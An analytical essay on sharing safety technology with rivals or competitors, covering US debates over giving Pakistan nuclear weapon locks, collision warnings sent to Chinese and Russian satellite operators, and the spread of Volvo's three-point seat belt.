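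Helping Pakistan or India posed a legal risk only to the country giving the help. Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty from seeking or receiving help in making nuclear weapons, but neither country has joined. Pakistan could therefore have accepted an American weapon lock without violating the treaty, though the United States might have violated it by supplying one.

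### The 1967 cut-off

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all done so, and China qualified with its first test in October 1964. India first exploded a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so both count as non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty.

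Changing the date would be extremely difficult. An amendment needs approval from a majority of the treaty's members, including all of its nuclear-weapon states and all members that sit on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even then, it binds only the countries that ratify it.

The ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so it does not apply to Russia, China or France. Article I would allow the United States to give China a lock, or even advice on designing a better warhead, as long as it did not hand over a weapon or control over one. This was true even before China joined the treaty in 1992, because the treaty defines nuclear-weapon states by the date of their first test. The Department of Energy was therefore wrong about the text in its 1982 answer to Harold Agnew. Sanger and Broad similarly describe the treaty as a possible obstacle to the French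 exchanges of the 1970s, although France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and the real legal difficulty was the Atomic Energy Act.

American officials had a political reason to insist on the cut-off. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, wrote that treating them as nuclear-weapon states would "break faith" with countries that could have built a bomb but had chosen not to, and might encourage others to "blast their way" into the group.

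### Would a lock have broken the treaty?

The State Department has not published a full legal argument against giving Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In 2005, the Congressional Research Service found no public statement of what the department thought would violate Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The department's lawyers reportedly held that the locks could induce Pakistan to build more weapons or to assemble the ones it had.

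The opposite view is that a lock helps nobody acquire a weapon. The analyst Gregory Giles took this position in "Safeguarding Undeclared Nuclear Arsenals" (1993), which Lewis ranks among the best arguments for sharing PALs. Giles thought such help would at most violate the spirit of the treaty. One senior American official also said the treaty was no obstacle.

The lawyers' argument has some support in the treaty's text. If "manufacture" covers the whole process, it may include assembling a bomb from finished parts, and Pakistan might have felt safer doing that with a lock installed. But the treaty's ban on inducing a country to make or acquire weapons does not mention inducing it to put existing weapons on alert. Pakistan was also building bombs mainly because of India, so a lock probably would not have had much influence on how many it built.

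Giles's argument works well for existing weapons but less well for new ones. Pakistan has built most of its warheads since 2007. American engineers who designed a lock to go deep inside those warheads would have been designing part of a nuclear weapon for a non-nuclear-weapon state, which looks much like assisting in the weapon's manufacture. Explaining the general idea of a coded lock is much further from anything the treaty forbids. The legal answer should therefore depend on the kind of help the United States gave, and a single ruling on "PALs" was too crude.

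The spirit of the treaty does not settle the question either. The preamble says that the spread of nuclear weapons would make nuclear war more likely, which is a reason not to reward countries that acquire them. But it also calls for every effort to avert such a war, and a lock on a Pakistani warhead might help prevent one.

According to Sanger and Broad, a legal analysis after September 2001 found that aiding Pakistan's weapons program would violate American and international law, even if the aid was only protective gear. The administration nevertheless gave Pakistan fences and other equipment, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the law.

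Officials apparently justified the equipment by its other uses, but Article I makes no exception for equipment that has them. Even an ordinary fence supports a nuclear arsenal if it surrounds a warhead store. If Article I is read strictly enough to forbid locks because they make an arsenal easier to keep, it probably forbids the fence too. The Congressional Research Service gives food aid as the extreme case, since it could free up money for bombs. Nobody treats food aid as a violation, and lawyers instead ask how closely the help is connected to the weapons program.

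Some of the reported contacts concerned the weapons more directly than help with fences would. The joint committee on secure codes that Grotto and Hammer describe met in 2000, two years after officials in the same administration had ruled that sharing security techniques was illegal. According to Kerr and Nikitin, Pervez Musharraf said in 2009 that Pakistan had given State Department experts "insight into the command and control" of its weapons. The experts may only have listened, but advice on command and control, like a lock, affects who can use a weapon.

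Congress also seems to have believed that the treaty allowed some help of this kind. A 2002 law made it American policy to encourage and, where appropriate, work with India and Pakistan to set up "modern, effective systems to protect and secure nuclear devices and materiel" by the end of September 2003. The systems were supposed to prevent theft, accidents and unauthorized use. Congress required any help to be consistent with the treaty but didn't explain what kinds of help would be. Its negotiators added that talks on the subject would not amount to recognizing either country as a nuclear-weapon state.

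### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act is clearer than the treaty and often stricter on the giver. It applies to information given to any country, including allies and other nuclear-weapon states. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it protects all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified the information or formally removed it from the protected category. A drawing of a lock inside a warhead would almost certainly be protected.

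The act forbids any exchange of Restricted Data with other nations outside a few approved routes. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, allows the president to authorize four kinds of cooperation:

- civilian work, such as reactors and health and safety, which may not involve data on how to design or build weapons;
- military planning and training with countries that contribute substantially to mutual defense, which is how NATO allies learned to handle American weapons;
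- exchanges about the weapons themselves, with a country that contributes to mutual defense and has already made "substantial progress" in developing its own;
- cooperation on controlling and accounting for nuclear weapons and materials, on verifying treaties, or on common rules for classifying data.

Each requires a formal agreement for cooperation and a finding by the president that sharing would not create an unreasonable security risk. In 2005 the United States had no such agreement with India or Pakistan.

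The provision for exchanging weapons information, which Congress added in 1958, suited Britain, the only country that qualified at the time. The president may use it only when the data is "necessary to improve" the recipient's "atomic weapon design, development, or fabrication capability". A president who made that finding for Pakistan would have come close to admitting a violation of Article I. The Congressional Research Service thought such an authorization unlikely in any case, because improving Pakistani or Indian weapons was not in the American interest.

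The route for control and accounting is more promising. Congress added it in October 1994, two months before the warhead safety agreement with Russia. It does not require the recipient to be a military partner or the data to improve the recipient's weapons, although the president must find that sharing serves the security of both countries. A president determined to share PALs with Pakistan could have argued that a lock is a means of "control of and accounting for atomic weapons", although the phrase seems to refer mainly to keeping track of them. The administration would still have needed a formal agreement and had to deal with Article I.

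### Declassification and unclassified talks

The U.S. government can avoid these requirements by declassifying the information. The Energy and Defense Departments decide together whether data on the military use of weapons is safe to publish, and the president decides if they disagree. The two departments can also move such data out of the Restricted Data category and protect it as ordinary defense secrets, but this does not help much with a rival because the U.S. Code still forbids passing the data to another country without an agreement.

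When the government declassifies a secret, it cannot choose who learns it, so declassification is not an option for the tamper protection in modern permissive action links (PALs). According to Sanger and Broad, the United States and Russia both declassified some warhead information after the Cold War to share safety and security measures faster. Their formal exchange on warhead safety covered only unclassified information.

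Talks about general concepts were legal under the act because an American who explains something the government has already made public discloses no Restricted Data. Officials could therefore discuss the principle of PALs with Soviet visitors in 1963, and American experts could have done the same with Pakistanis 40 years later. But the recipient may learn very little from such talks. The Congressional Research Service judged in 2005 that India and Pakistan had probably already exhausted the public sources on PALs.

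Negative guidance to France was legally much more doubtful. The Americans commented on French designs without describing their own. But the act covers all information about weapon design, and an expert who rules out an approach because of what he has learned from secret tests is surely passing on information, even if in a sense he hands over no American data. Richard Ullman understandably concluded that the program broke the law.

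### How much the law decided

The treaty allowed the United States to share locks with China, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared improving Chinese warheads and revealing details of American ones. The Atomic Energy Act would have complicated a transfer. Congress created a new legal route for such cooperation in 1994, but the United States did not use it to share locks with China.

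Britain faced the fewest legal obstacles of any country, but it reportedly showed little interest in American proposals to share PALs. Removing the legal barriers for other countries would therefore not have guaranteed a transfer.

Either the law or Pakistan's distrust of American engineers and devices would probably have been enough to stop a transfer of American locks to Pakistan. If the lawyers had approved the idea, the two countries would most likely have discussed PALs in more detail, and Pakistan would still have built its own.

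American presidents had also set aside legal penalties for Pakistan's nuclear program when they wanted its help badly enough. A 1977 law cut off aid to countries that imported the technology to make bomb fuel. The Carter, Reagan and first Bush administrations waived the penalties because Pakistan was supporting Afghan guerrillas against the Soviet army. A later law required the president to certify that Pakistan had no bomb before it could receive aid. President Bush declined to do so shortly after the Soviets left Afghanistan, and aid stopped. The United States imposed new sanctions after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests and lifted many of them in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help again.

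India gained an even larger exception. In 2005 the Congressional Research Service found no precedent for exempting a nuclear cooperation agreement from the rule that a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities. Congress permitted an exemption for India the following year and approved a civilian nuclear agreement with it in 2008. The agreement did not cover weapons, and no president could have waived Article I in the same way. Still, the exemption suggests that the Atomic Energy Act would have been a smaller obstacle to sharing locks if an administration had been willing to fight for the idea in Congress.

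The law had more influence on the kind of help Pakistan received. Because of it, officials favored fences, detectors and training, which they could defend as ordinary security assistance, and kept discussion of locks to what was publicly known. Agnew thought this was a mistake. When lawyers objected that the technology was classified, he called the objection "nonsense", and he was right that the government could declassify whatever it chose. But the United States had good reason to keep secret most of the parts of a permissive action link (PAL) that Pakistan could not find in public sources.

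## Collision warnings to Chinese and Russian satellite operators

Since 2010 the United States has regularly warned Chinese and Russian satellite operators, including military ones, when one of their satellites may hit something. These warnings are much easier to share than weapon locks because the operator needs only the result of the American calculation.

### From tracking to a warning

The US military tracks objects in orbit with radars, telescopes and satellite-based sensors. It can't watch every object all the time, so analysts use recent observations to calculate each object's orbit and predict where it will go next. Bird, who was an officer at US Strategic Command in 2010, writes in *Sharing Space Situational Awareness Data* that the most accurate predictions at that time accounted for air drag, the pressure of sunlight and the pull of the Moon and Sun.

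Computers then compare the predicted path of every active satellite with the paths of all other tracked objects. Specialists call this screening and call a predicted close approach a conjunction. In 2010 the military sent an emergency warning if a satellite in low orbit would pass within 1 kilometer of another object, and within 200 meters of it in height, during the next 72 hours. For higher satellites the limit was 5 kilometers.

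The operator decides whether to move. A maneuver uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and may put it in the path of something else. Distance alone is a poor guide to whether a maneuver is worthwhile, because a predicted miss of 600 meters means little if the prediction could be wrong by a kilometer. Operators therefore estimate the probability of a collision. For small objects that pass each other quickly, a short formula is usually close enough:

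Pc = R² / (2 × s1 × s2) × exp(−(x1²/s1² + x2²/s2²) / 2)

It describes the moment of closest approach, seen along the direction in which one object moves past the other:

- Pc is the probability of collision.
- R is the combined radius of the two objects, which collide if their centers come closer than this.
- x1 and x2 are the predicted miss distances in two directions at right angles, such as up-down and left-right.
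- s1 and s2 are the typical errors (standard deviations) in those two distances, combining the uncertainty about both objects.
- exp is the exponential function, which here shrinks quickly as the miss distance grows relative to the errors.

The formula assumes the errors follow a bell curve in both directions. It multiplies the height of that curve at the point of a direct hit by πR², the area of a circle of radius R, and the π cancels out.

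Suppose R is 10 meters, both errors are 500 meters, and the objects are predicted to miss each other by 600 meters in one direction and zero in the other. The first part of the formula is 100 / 500,000, or 0.0002. The exponential part is about 0.49, so the probability is about 1 in 10,000. Operators generally move their satellites when the risk is higher than that (Silverstein 2023, *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*), so this case is borderline.

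Better tracking could show whether the satellite needs to move. If both errors were 100 meters and the predicted miss was still 600 meters, the probability of a collision would drop to about 1 in 13 billion, and the operator could leave the satellite in its current orbit. Much worse tracking would also lower the probability, to about 1 in 500,000 with errors of 5 kilometers, but only because the objects' positions would be so uncertain.

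Most warnings don't lead to a maneuver. *More Nations on Orbit More Concern*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the military issued about 23 warnings a day in 2014 and logged 121 avoidance maneuvers that year. That is about one maneuver for every 70 warnings.

### How the policy began

In January 2007 China tested an anti-satellite missile on one of its own defunct weather satellites, creating about 3,500 pieces of debris. In February 2009 a dead Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2251, hit Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite. The collision created about 1,500 pieces larger than 10 centimeters, according to the U.S. Space Force.

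The American military had tracked satellites for decades but failed to prevent the 2009 collision. Bird writes that at the start of that year it screened only the satellites that mattered most to the Defense Department for possible collisions, fewer than 200 of about 1,100 active ones. After the collision it added analysts and computers, and by 2010 it was screening all active satellites.

*Nearly 400 satellite crash notices sent to Russia, China* (Clark 2011) reports that the Air Force began emailing warnings to all operators in early 2010. That June the White House published a new National Space Policy that supported sharing tracking information with companies and other countries. A year later Frank Rose, a State Department official, gave the first figures in a speech in Prague, *Defining Space Security for the 21st Century* (Rose 2011). The United States had sent 252 notices to Russia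 and 147 to China over the previous year. Debris from China's weapon test alone had led to about 677 warnings to operators since May 2010.

The United States acted largely out of self-interest. Bird conceded that the policy could be called selfish, since the country depended so heavily on satellites that it might suffer most from another collision. Rose also saw the warnings as a way to build confidence and a basis for wider talks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon hoped countries receiving regular warnings would start telling it about their own planned maneuvers.

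One objection is that the warnings protect satellites that China or Russia could use in a war. In Defense One's *US-China mil-to-mil thaw reaches space* (2024), General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said China had tripled its surveillance satellites since 2018 so that it could track and target American and allied forces. He still wanted a regular way to exchange safety information with China. Such an exchange makes sense because China can replace a satellite lost in a collision, but the debris may threaten American satellites for years.

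### What the United States holds back

The first warnings gave only the names of the objects, the time of closest approach, and the miss distance, overall and in each direction. They left out the position errors, s1 and s2, so an operator couldn't calculate the probability of a collision or tell which way to move. Operators had to propose one maneuver at a time and wait for the Americans to work out the new miss distance. Bird compared this to Marco Polo, the game in which a player with closed eyes finds the others by calling out. It was also much like the negative guidance that American experts gave French weapon designers.

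In May 2010 the military began to include the errors. Within two weeks, one operator reported that the extra information had spared it two unnecessary maneuvers. In July the military introduced fuller messages with the position, speed and uncertainty of both objects. It posted these on a private part of its website, where operators could see only the messages about their own satellites.

The extra detail was useful to operators, but it revealed more about American tracking. The error estimates in a message show how precisely the United States can follow the two objects. One message reveals little, but a country that collected hundreds could probably work out which orbits the American sensors cover well. The military also screened satellites against about 6,000 objects missing from its public catalog. Some were classified, and a warning about one of these could reveal its rough location. Bird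 writes that officials reviewed some of the old secrecy rules and decided that withholding the data was riskier than sharing it.

The United States was more careful with China. In December 2014 General John Hyten, who led Air Force Space Command, agreed to send warnings directly to Chinese satellite operators. SpaceNews reported that the arrangement did not cover more specific tracking data, and that the two governments were still discussing whether China could have more detailed collision information.

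Even a bare warning can be useful for intelligence. Dean Cheng, a China specialist at the Heritage Foundation, suggested in Breaking Defense's *China Reaches Out To US For Space Data* that China might compare the warnings with its own tracking data to find out what the Americans could see that it couldn't. The United States might also learn which Chinese organizations handled such data.

### The law

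The law is simpler here than it was for weapon locks. The U.S. Code's *Space situational awareness services and information* (2020) lets the defense secretary share tracking services with outsiders, including foreign governments, if this is consistent with national security. Congress wrote this broad authority in 2009 to replace a pilot program.

An operator that wants the full service must sign an agreement to pay any charges, although the agreement says there are none, and not to share the data without permission. Military lawyers approved an exception for emergencies, so the United States can warn any operators about a dangerous approach, including Chinese and Russian ones, even if they have not signed.

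The American military has been freer than NASA to email Chinese satellite operators because the Wolf Amendment does not cover the armed forces. The amendment, a condition that Congress has attached to NASA's funding since 2011, prevents the agency from paying for work with China without approval from Congress and the FBI (Werner, 2025, *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination*).

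### Warnings without replies

In 2010 a handful of governments insisted on receiving collision warnings through diplomats. The State Department sent these warnings to the American embassy in each country, which passed them to the host government, which passed them to the operator. This used up part of the 72 hours. The military also had no contact details for the operators of about 70 active satellites.

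In 2014, warnings to China and Russia still went through the State Department, and often also through the Chinese and Russian foreign ministries. Hyten said the delay was "sometimes too long." China had never acknowledged the warnings, so the Americans didn't know whether anyone read them. In July 2014, China's foreign ministry promised email addresses for the right organizations, and by December China had asked to receive the warnings directly. This request is better evidence than the number of notices sent that Chinese operators valued the warnings.

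The direct line produced little communication. In Payload's *US Urges Open Comms With Beijing in Orbit*, Lieutenant General John Shaw, then deputy commander of US Space Command, said the military had "a couple" of Chinese email addresses and never got a response. By April 2024, communication had improved somewhat. Whiting said China had contacted the Americans about space safety twice in roughly six months, although it still didn't always answer their messages.

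A missing reply does little harm when the other object is debris, because only one side can move. When both objects are working satellites, each operator needs to know what the other will do, because they may steer into each other if both move. NASA used to write to the Chinese that it would maneuver and that they should hold still, but it often got no reply. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, recalled that both sides once maneuvered at the same time and "fortunately we missed."

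Drew told a conference in Sydney in October 2025 that China's space agency had just sent NASA a message of this kind for the first time. The simple email contained the information NASA needed, and recommended that NASA not maneuver while China did. Chinese companies had also begun contacting the Western satellite operators OneWeb and SpaceX. Drew inferred from this that somebody in the Chinese government had given permission.

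### Disputes over Starlink

Operators who exchange messages can still disagree about what is dangerous. In late 2021 China told the UN secretary-general that it had moved its space station twice, in July and October of that year, to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The United States replied that no Starlink satellite had come close enough to endanger the station. Silverstein suggests that China may have been more cautious, or that the two countries may have used different instruments or methods of analysis.

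Any of these could explain the dispute. Earlier that year, European analysts put the chance of a collision between a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket stage at 1 in 5, while others put it at 1 in 50. The choice of threshold matters just as much. In the earlier example, an operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would move when the predicted miss was less than about 590 meters, while one with a threshold of 3 in 10 million would move at about 1,800 meters. A space station is also larger than most satellites, and doubling R makes a collision four times as likely. China could therefore have had good reason to move its station away from a satellite that the United States considered harmless.

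SpaceX itself now uses the stricter of these thresholds. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) reports that SpaceX's satellites move when the risk of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, and that they made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers in six months. A large fleet needs to be this cautious because small risks add up across more than 11,000 satellites. If SpaceX had ignored that many approaches and each had carried a 1 in 10,000 risk, it could have expected about 20 collisions, though most of the approaches were surely much less dangerous.

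All this maneuvering makes it harder for other operators to predict where Starlink satellites will be, so SpaceX publishes the satellites' ephemerides every hour. An ephemeris is a table of a satellite's predicted positions, including planned maneuvers if the operator discloses them. Many other operators don't publish theirs. SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that happened within four hours of an unannounced maneuver by another satellite, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). After such a maneuver, trackers can lose a satellite for hours or days.

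New launches cause similar trouble, and a collision warning doesn't settle who should contact whom after a rocket has released its satellites. In December 2025 Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink, complained that a satellite from a recent Chinese launch had passed about 200 meters from a Starlink satellite, and that nobody had coordinated with SpaceX beforehand. CAS Space, the Chinese company that launched it, replied that the approach came almost two days after its rocket released the satellite, when the company's part of the mission was over.

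At a conference in Turkey in October 2026, Nicolls called on operators everywhere to share their ephemeris. Sayers (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that he showed a chart of those that didn't. Chinese and Russian organizations stood out, but the chart also included some in the United States, Europe and Japan. SpaceX says only about half of the operators whose maneuvering satellites Starlink encountered in 2026 shared their data.

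This asks much more of an operator than reading a warning does, because the operator has to reveal its own plans, and a spy satellite's plans show what it will fly over and when. China and Russia could probably, without giving up much, share data on commercial satellites, as SpaceX does, and keep data on military ones secret. That would close some of the gaps but not all of them.

### Who sends the warnings now

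The United States is moving its public warning service from the military to the Commerce Department under a 2018 presidential directive. The new service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), was still in pilot mode in August 2026 because of budget uncertainty, according to Jewett (2026), *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*. Oktenli counts 70 pilot users with a total of more than 11,345 satellites, and ten national governments with accounts.

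The delay is awkward because Congress has already narrowed the military's authority. Since January 2024, the defense secretary has been able to share tracking information only when doing so is necessary for national security, as PolicyRisk's *Space Situational Awareness Services and Information* explains. Before then, sharing only had to be consistent with national security. The military was still warning China and Russia in April 2024, and officials can argue that preventing debris is a matter of national security. But the new wording would make it easier for a future defense secretary to justify ending warnings to rivals.

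SpaceX has started its own warning service, Stargaze, which spots passing objects with the cameras that Starlink satellites already use to orient themselves by the stars. In August 2026 the company expanded the free service for commercial operators, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). Participants submit their flight data, and SpaceX checks it for possible collisions.

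Chinese and Russian operators have a reason to hesitate before joining Stargaze. SpaceX has agreed to give the US military Stargaze observations in return for access to a military catalog of orbits, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026). The Space Force says its exchanges with companies involve no classified information, but the agreement is not public. A Chinese operator that joined would have to trust SpaceX with its flight plans without knowing exactly what the company shares with the Pentagon, whereas it can read an emergency warning from the US military without sharing any data.

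## Volvo's seat belt patent and the slow spread of a free design

Volvo let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt. The case shows how a safety technology spreads without most of the obstacles to sharing weapon locks. The design held no military secrets, and no law kept Volvo from sharing it. A carmaker in the 1960s could copy the belt by buying a Volvo and measuring it, and could test the belt in a crash if it distrusted the design. The belt still spread slowly. In 1983, 24 years after Volvo introduced it, only about one American driver in seven was wearing a seat belt of any kind.

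### How the belt works

When a car hits something, it stops within a fraction of a second, but the people inside keep moving until something stops them. If a person of mass m is traveling at speed v and comes to rest over a distance d, the average force on that person is:

F = m × v² / (2 × d)

Stopping a 75-kilogram driver from 50 kilometers an hour over half a meter takes an average force of about 14,500 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 tonnes. A belt has to put that load on parts of the body that can bear it.

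Nils Bohlin had designed ejection seats for the Swedish aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him in 1958. He designed his seat belt with one strap across the hips and another diagonally across the chest, so that it would press on the pelvis and the rib cage. *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (Bohlin 1977) describes these as the strongest parts of the human body.

Earlier belts often passed much of the load to the seat. In his US patent, *Safety belt*, Bohlin explains that even in a slow collision the backrest could bend forward or the whole seat could tear loose. He fixed his belt to the body of the car instead, at one point behind the shoulder and two on the floor, one on each side of the seat.

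The most important detail is where the two straps meet. In an older design, the Y-type, they met in front of the wearer's abdomen, at a buckle on a short strap. In a crash, the chest strap could pull the lap strap up off the pelvis and into the soft organs above it. Bohlin put the buckle below the hip and anchored it directly to the car. The straps then form a V with its point near the floor, so the chest strap can't lift the lap strap.

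Both straps are a single length of webbing that slides through the buckle. The wearer can fasten the belt with one hand and tighten both straps with one adjustment. Bohlin made ease of use his first design goal because even a strong belt was useless if people didn't wear it.

### Belts before Bohlin's

Belts that held both the hips and the chest existed long before Volvo's. Bohlin noted that a Frenchman named Leveau had patented one in 1903. Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven applied for a US patent on a combined lap and shoulder belt in 1951 and received it in 1955. DeHaven ran a research program at Cornell University on how people were injured in crashes. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that the Cornell researchers found that being thrown out of a car more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Many drivers at the time believed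 it was safer to be thrown clear of a wreck.

Volvo's interest in belts came partly from Vattenfall, the Swedish state power company, which had about 1,500 vehicles and saw travel accidents among its staff rise sharply between 1953 and 1954. According to Vattenfall, it asked the manufacturers of its vehicles to provide belts, but they showed little interest because they thought belts would make driving seem dangerous to motorists. Vattenfall gave the job to two of its engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman. They dropped cars with dummies inside from a crane and developed a single diagonal belt, which was the usual type in Sweden until the mid-1960s.

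Stig Lindgren, a surgeon who advised the Vattenfall group, knew Gunnar Engellau, the new head of Volvo, and persuaded him to take up the idea. Volvo soon sold the diagonal belt as an accessory and in 1958 made it standard in some models. But when the company investigated accidents, it found that people could slide under the belt or fly out if a door opened. According to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, a relative of Engellau's had also died in a crash, partly because of the belt's faults. Engellau asked Bohlin for a better belt.

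Bohlin improved a known kind of belt, so it was not obvious that he could patent the result. *Life-saving invention*, by the Swedish Intellectual Property Office, says the office was unsure whether his belt was new, since another three-point belt already existed. A Swedish firm owned by the Ottosson brothers had applied for a patent on one in 1957 and received it in 1961. The firm lost the patent in 1965, when a competitor showed that Saab's rally cars had used three-point belts before the brothers applied. Autoliv's *Why not to wear a seatbelt?* tells this story from the side of the competitor, which later became Autoliv. Volvo could not give away the rights to the brothers' belt between 1961 and 1965, because their firm held the patent.

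### What Volvo gave up

Volvo patented Bohlin's belt, although Iowa's transportation department says it did not (Iowa DOT, 2024). Bohlin applied in Sweden in August 1958 and in the United States a year later. The US Patent Office granted the American patent in July 1962, with Volvo as the owner. Volvo could have used it to stop other companies from making the belt, or to charge them for doing so.

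Volvo Cars writes that it "immediately" made its seat belt patent available to all carmakers, which would mean in or soon after 1959. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* describes the terms as "without payment or claims". But Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile by an American program that promotes invention, dates the decision to about 1963, when Volvo had begun to fit the belt in all its cars worldwide. Both dates could be partly right if Volvo decided early not to charge anyone but found few interested carmakers outside Scandinavia until it brought the belt to the United States.

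These accounts date from decades later, and they don't quote any license, announcement or letter to other carmakers from the time. According to a popular quotation, Volvo decided that the belt "had more value as a free life-saving tool than something to profit from." The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced those words to an article a British car dealer published in 2013.

Bohlin reviewed the belt's history in 1977 and again in *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (Bohlin 1981), and did not mention a gift in either paper. He wrote that the belt's main features had once been unique to Volvo and that other manufacturers had since adopted some of them, partly because of regulations. The Volvo (1999) press release for the belt's fortieth anniversary has the heading "For the benefit of mankind", but it also does not mention the patent's release.

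The story could still be true. Volvo clearly owned the patent, and its competitors clearly came to use the design. No account mentions a royalty or a lawsuit, and a company that never enforced its patent would leave few documents behind. But a cautious carmaker about to order millions of belts would want a written promise that it could use the design, rather than rely on Volvo not to enforce the patent. It isn't clear that Volvo gave its competitors that promise.

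### Why Volvo shared the design

Volvo Cars says it shared the invention to improve traffic safety. Engellau's family history and his enthusiasm for belts make this believable. Bohlin, who worked for him, credited him with personally promoting the work.

Giving the patent away also suited Volvo's business. Priceonomics, a business website, points out that it fitted the company's brand, and that hoarding the patent would have hurt Volvo's reputation for caring about safety. Volvo still benefits from the story. In 2019, on the belt's sixtieth anniversary, it opened a library of its safety research to other carmakers and presented this as part of the same tradition.

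Giving up royalties may not have looked like much of a sacrifice in 1959, because few carmakers wanted belts. The patent might also have failed in court, since many similar belts already existed. But Americans bought roughly 10 million new cars a year in the 1970s, so a royalty of one dollar per car would have brought Volvo about $10 million a year if it could have enforced the patent.

Volvo may also have seen an advantage in its design becoming the standard. When Sweden revised its belt regulations in 1966, the new rules adopted much of the approach Volvo had followed since 1959. Volvo's belts already met the rules, while some competitors had to change theirs. A company has less to lose by giving away a design that becomes the standard, though there is no evidence that Volvo shared the patent for this reason.

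A government that gives a rival a weapon lock gains safety only if the rival uses it. Volvo, by contrast, could earn a reputation for generosity even if no other company fitted the belt, and deaths in other companies' cars did not harm it. It therefore had good reason to share the design but less reason to make sure that others used it. To its credit, Volvo still did a lot to promote the belt. In The New Economy's *How Nils Bohlin invented the three-point safety belt*, Thomas Broberg, a safety adviser at Volvo Cars, says that the company toured the world with demonstrations, stunts and test results, and that it still took years to persuade the public and governments.

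### The study of 28,000 accidents

Volvo's best evidence came from *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin 1967). It covered 37,511 people in the front seats, mainly in two car models. Almost all the cars had three-point belts, but only 26 percent of the belts were in use, so Bohlin could compare people wearing belts with a large group who were not.

He found that the belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90 percent, depending on the speed and the kind of injury. People without belts died at all speeds, but nobody wearing a belt died in an accident below 60 miles per hour. The belt also fully prevented people from being thrown out of the car.

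Most of the 37,511 people in the study were not wearing belts. *Value of Belts* (1968), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported 51 deaths in the study, including three belt wearers who had apparently worn their belts too loose. Popular accounts often get this wrong. SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* says that all 37,511 people were wearing belts and that none of them died.

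If the belt had made no difference, and people with and without belts had had similar accidents, about 13 of the 51 dead would have been wearing one. Only three were, although with such small numbers the size of the effect is uncertain. The 496 serious injuries give a better estimate. Belt wearers suffered 73 of them, or 15 percent, which implies that the belt cut the risk of serious injury roughly in half.

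The comparison has some weaknesses. Belt use rose with age, and people who chose to wear belts may also have driven more carefully. The newspaper's totals include back-seat passengers, who probably wore belts less often. Volvo also plainly wanted the belt to look good. *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973) describes how Volvo's own staff collected the data when owners brought damaged cars to a dealer for repairs under guarantee.

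Later research supported the main finding, though. In 1977, Bohlin estimated from about 5,000 more recent accidents that the belt prevented 24 percent of all injuries and 68 percent of severe and fatal ones. *Lap-Shoulder Restraint Effectiveness in The United States* (Nelson 1971) examined 160 collisions from the files of General Motors, a competitor, and reported that 99 percent of people wearing lap and shoulder belts had minor injuries or none. Nelson added that people seldom used the belts. NHTSA estimates that three-point belts reduce the risk of dying in a crash by at least 45 percent.

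### Getting belts into cars

A seat belt protects people only if the manufacturer fits it and they wear it. In the 1950s American carmakers were reluctant even to fit belts, because they believed that talk of safety reminded customers of accidents and hurt sales.

Ford tested this belief in 1956 with an advertising campaign for safety features, including optional lap belts. One of its main supporters was Robert McNamara, who headed the Ford division and was later defense secretary when the Pentagon put locks on its nuclear weapons. General Motors disputed the value of belts and tried to discourage their use. Ford soon dropped the campaign, and the industry concluded that safety didn't sell.

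Ronan disagrees with that conclusion. One in seven buyers of a new Ford ordered belts, far more than the company had expected, even though belts were expensive, uncomfortable and hard to install. Many people feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. Ronan thinks Ford could have overcome these fears with better information, and that its retreat delayed action on car safety for almost ten years. He makes a fair case that Ford gave up too early, but six out of seven buyers did not order belts, so optional equipment alone would have left most people unprotected for a long time.

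Volvo made the three-point belt standard in the front seats, in Scandinavia in 1959 and in the United States in 1963, so it did not have to persuade each buyer to choose it. Its customers were skeptical at first, partly because they had disliked the older diagonal belt.

Seat belts spread quickly in Sweden even before the law required them. The national road authority estimated in 1962 that more than 60 percent of Swedish cars had belts in front. But almost all the three-point belts were in Volvos, and most other cars had the diagonal type. When other manufacturers replaced the diagonal belt, many chose the Y-type, which had a higher buckle, over Volvo's safer design, which they could have used for free. Bohlin thought they did so because the Y-type was easier to install and market.

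Swedish regulations in 1966 banned the diagonal belt in seats next to a door and, in practice, the Y-type as well. From the 1969 model year, Sweden required three-point belts in the front seats, ten years after Volvo made them standard.

The United States required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from January 1968. American manufacturers commonly met this rule with a lap belt and a separate shoulder belt, which were harder to fasten than Bohlin's design. They generally did not switch to a single joined belt until the 1974 models. Germany made belts compulsory in new cars in 1974.

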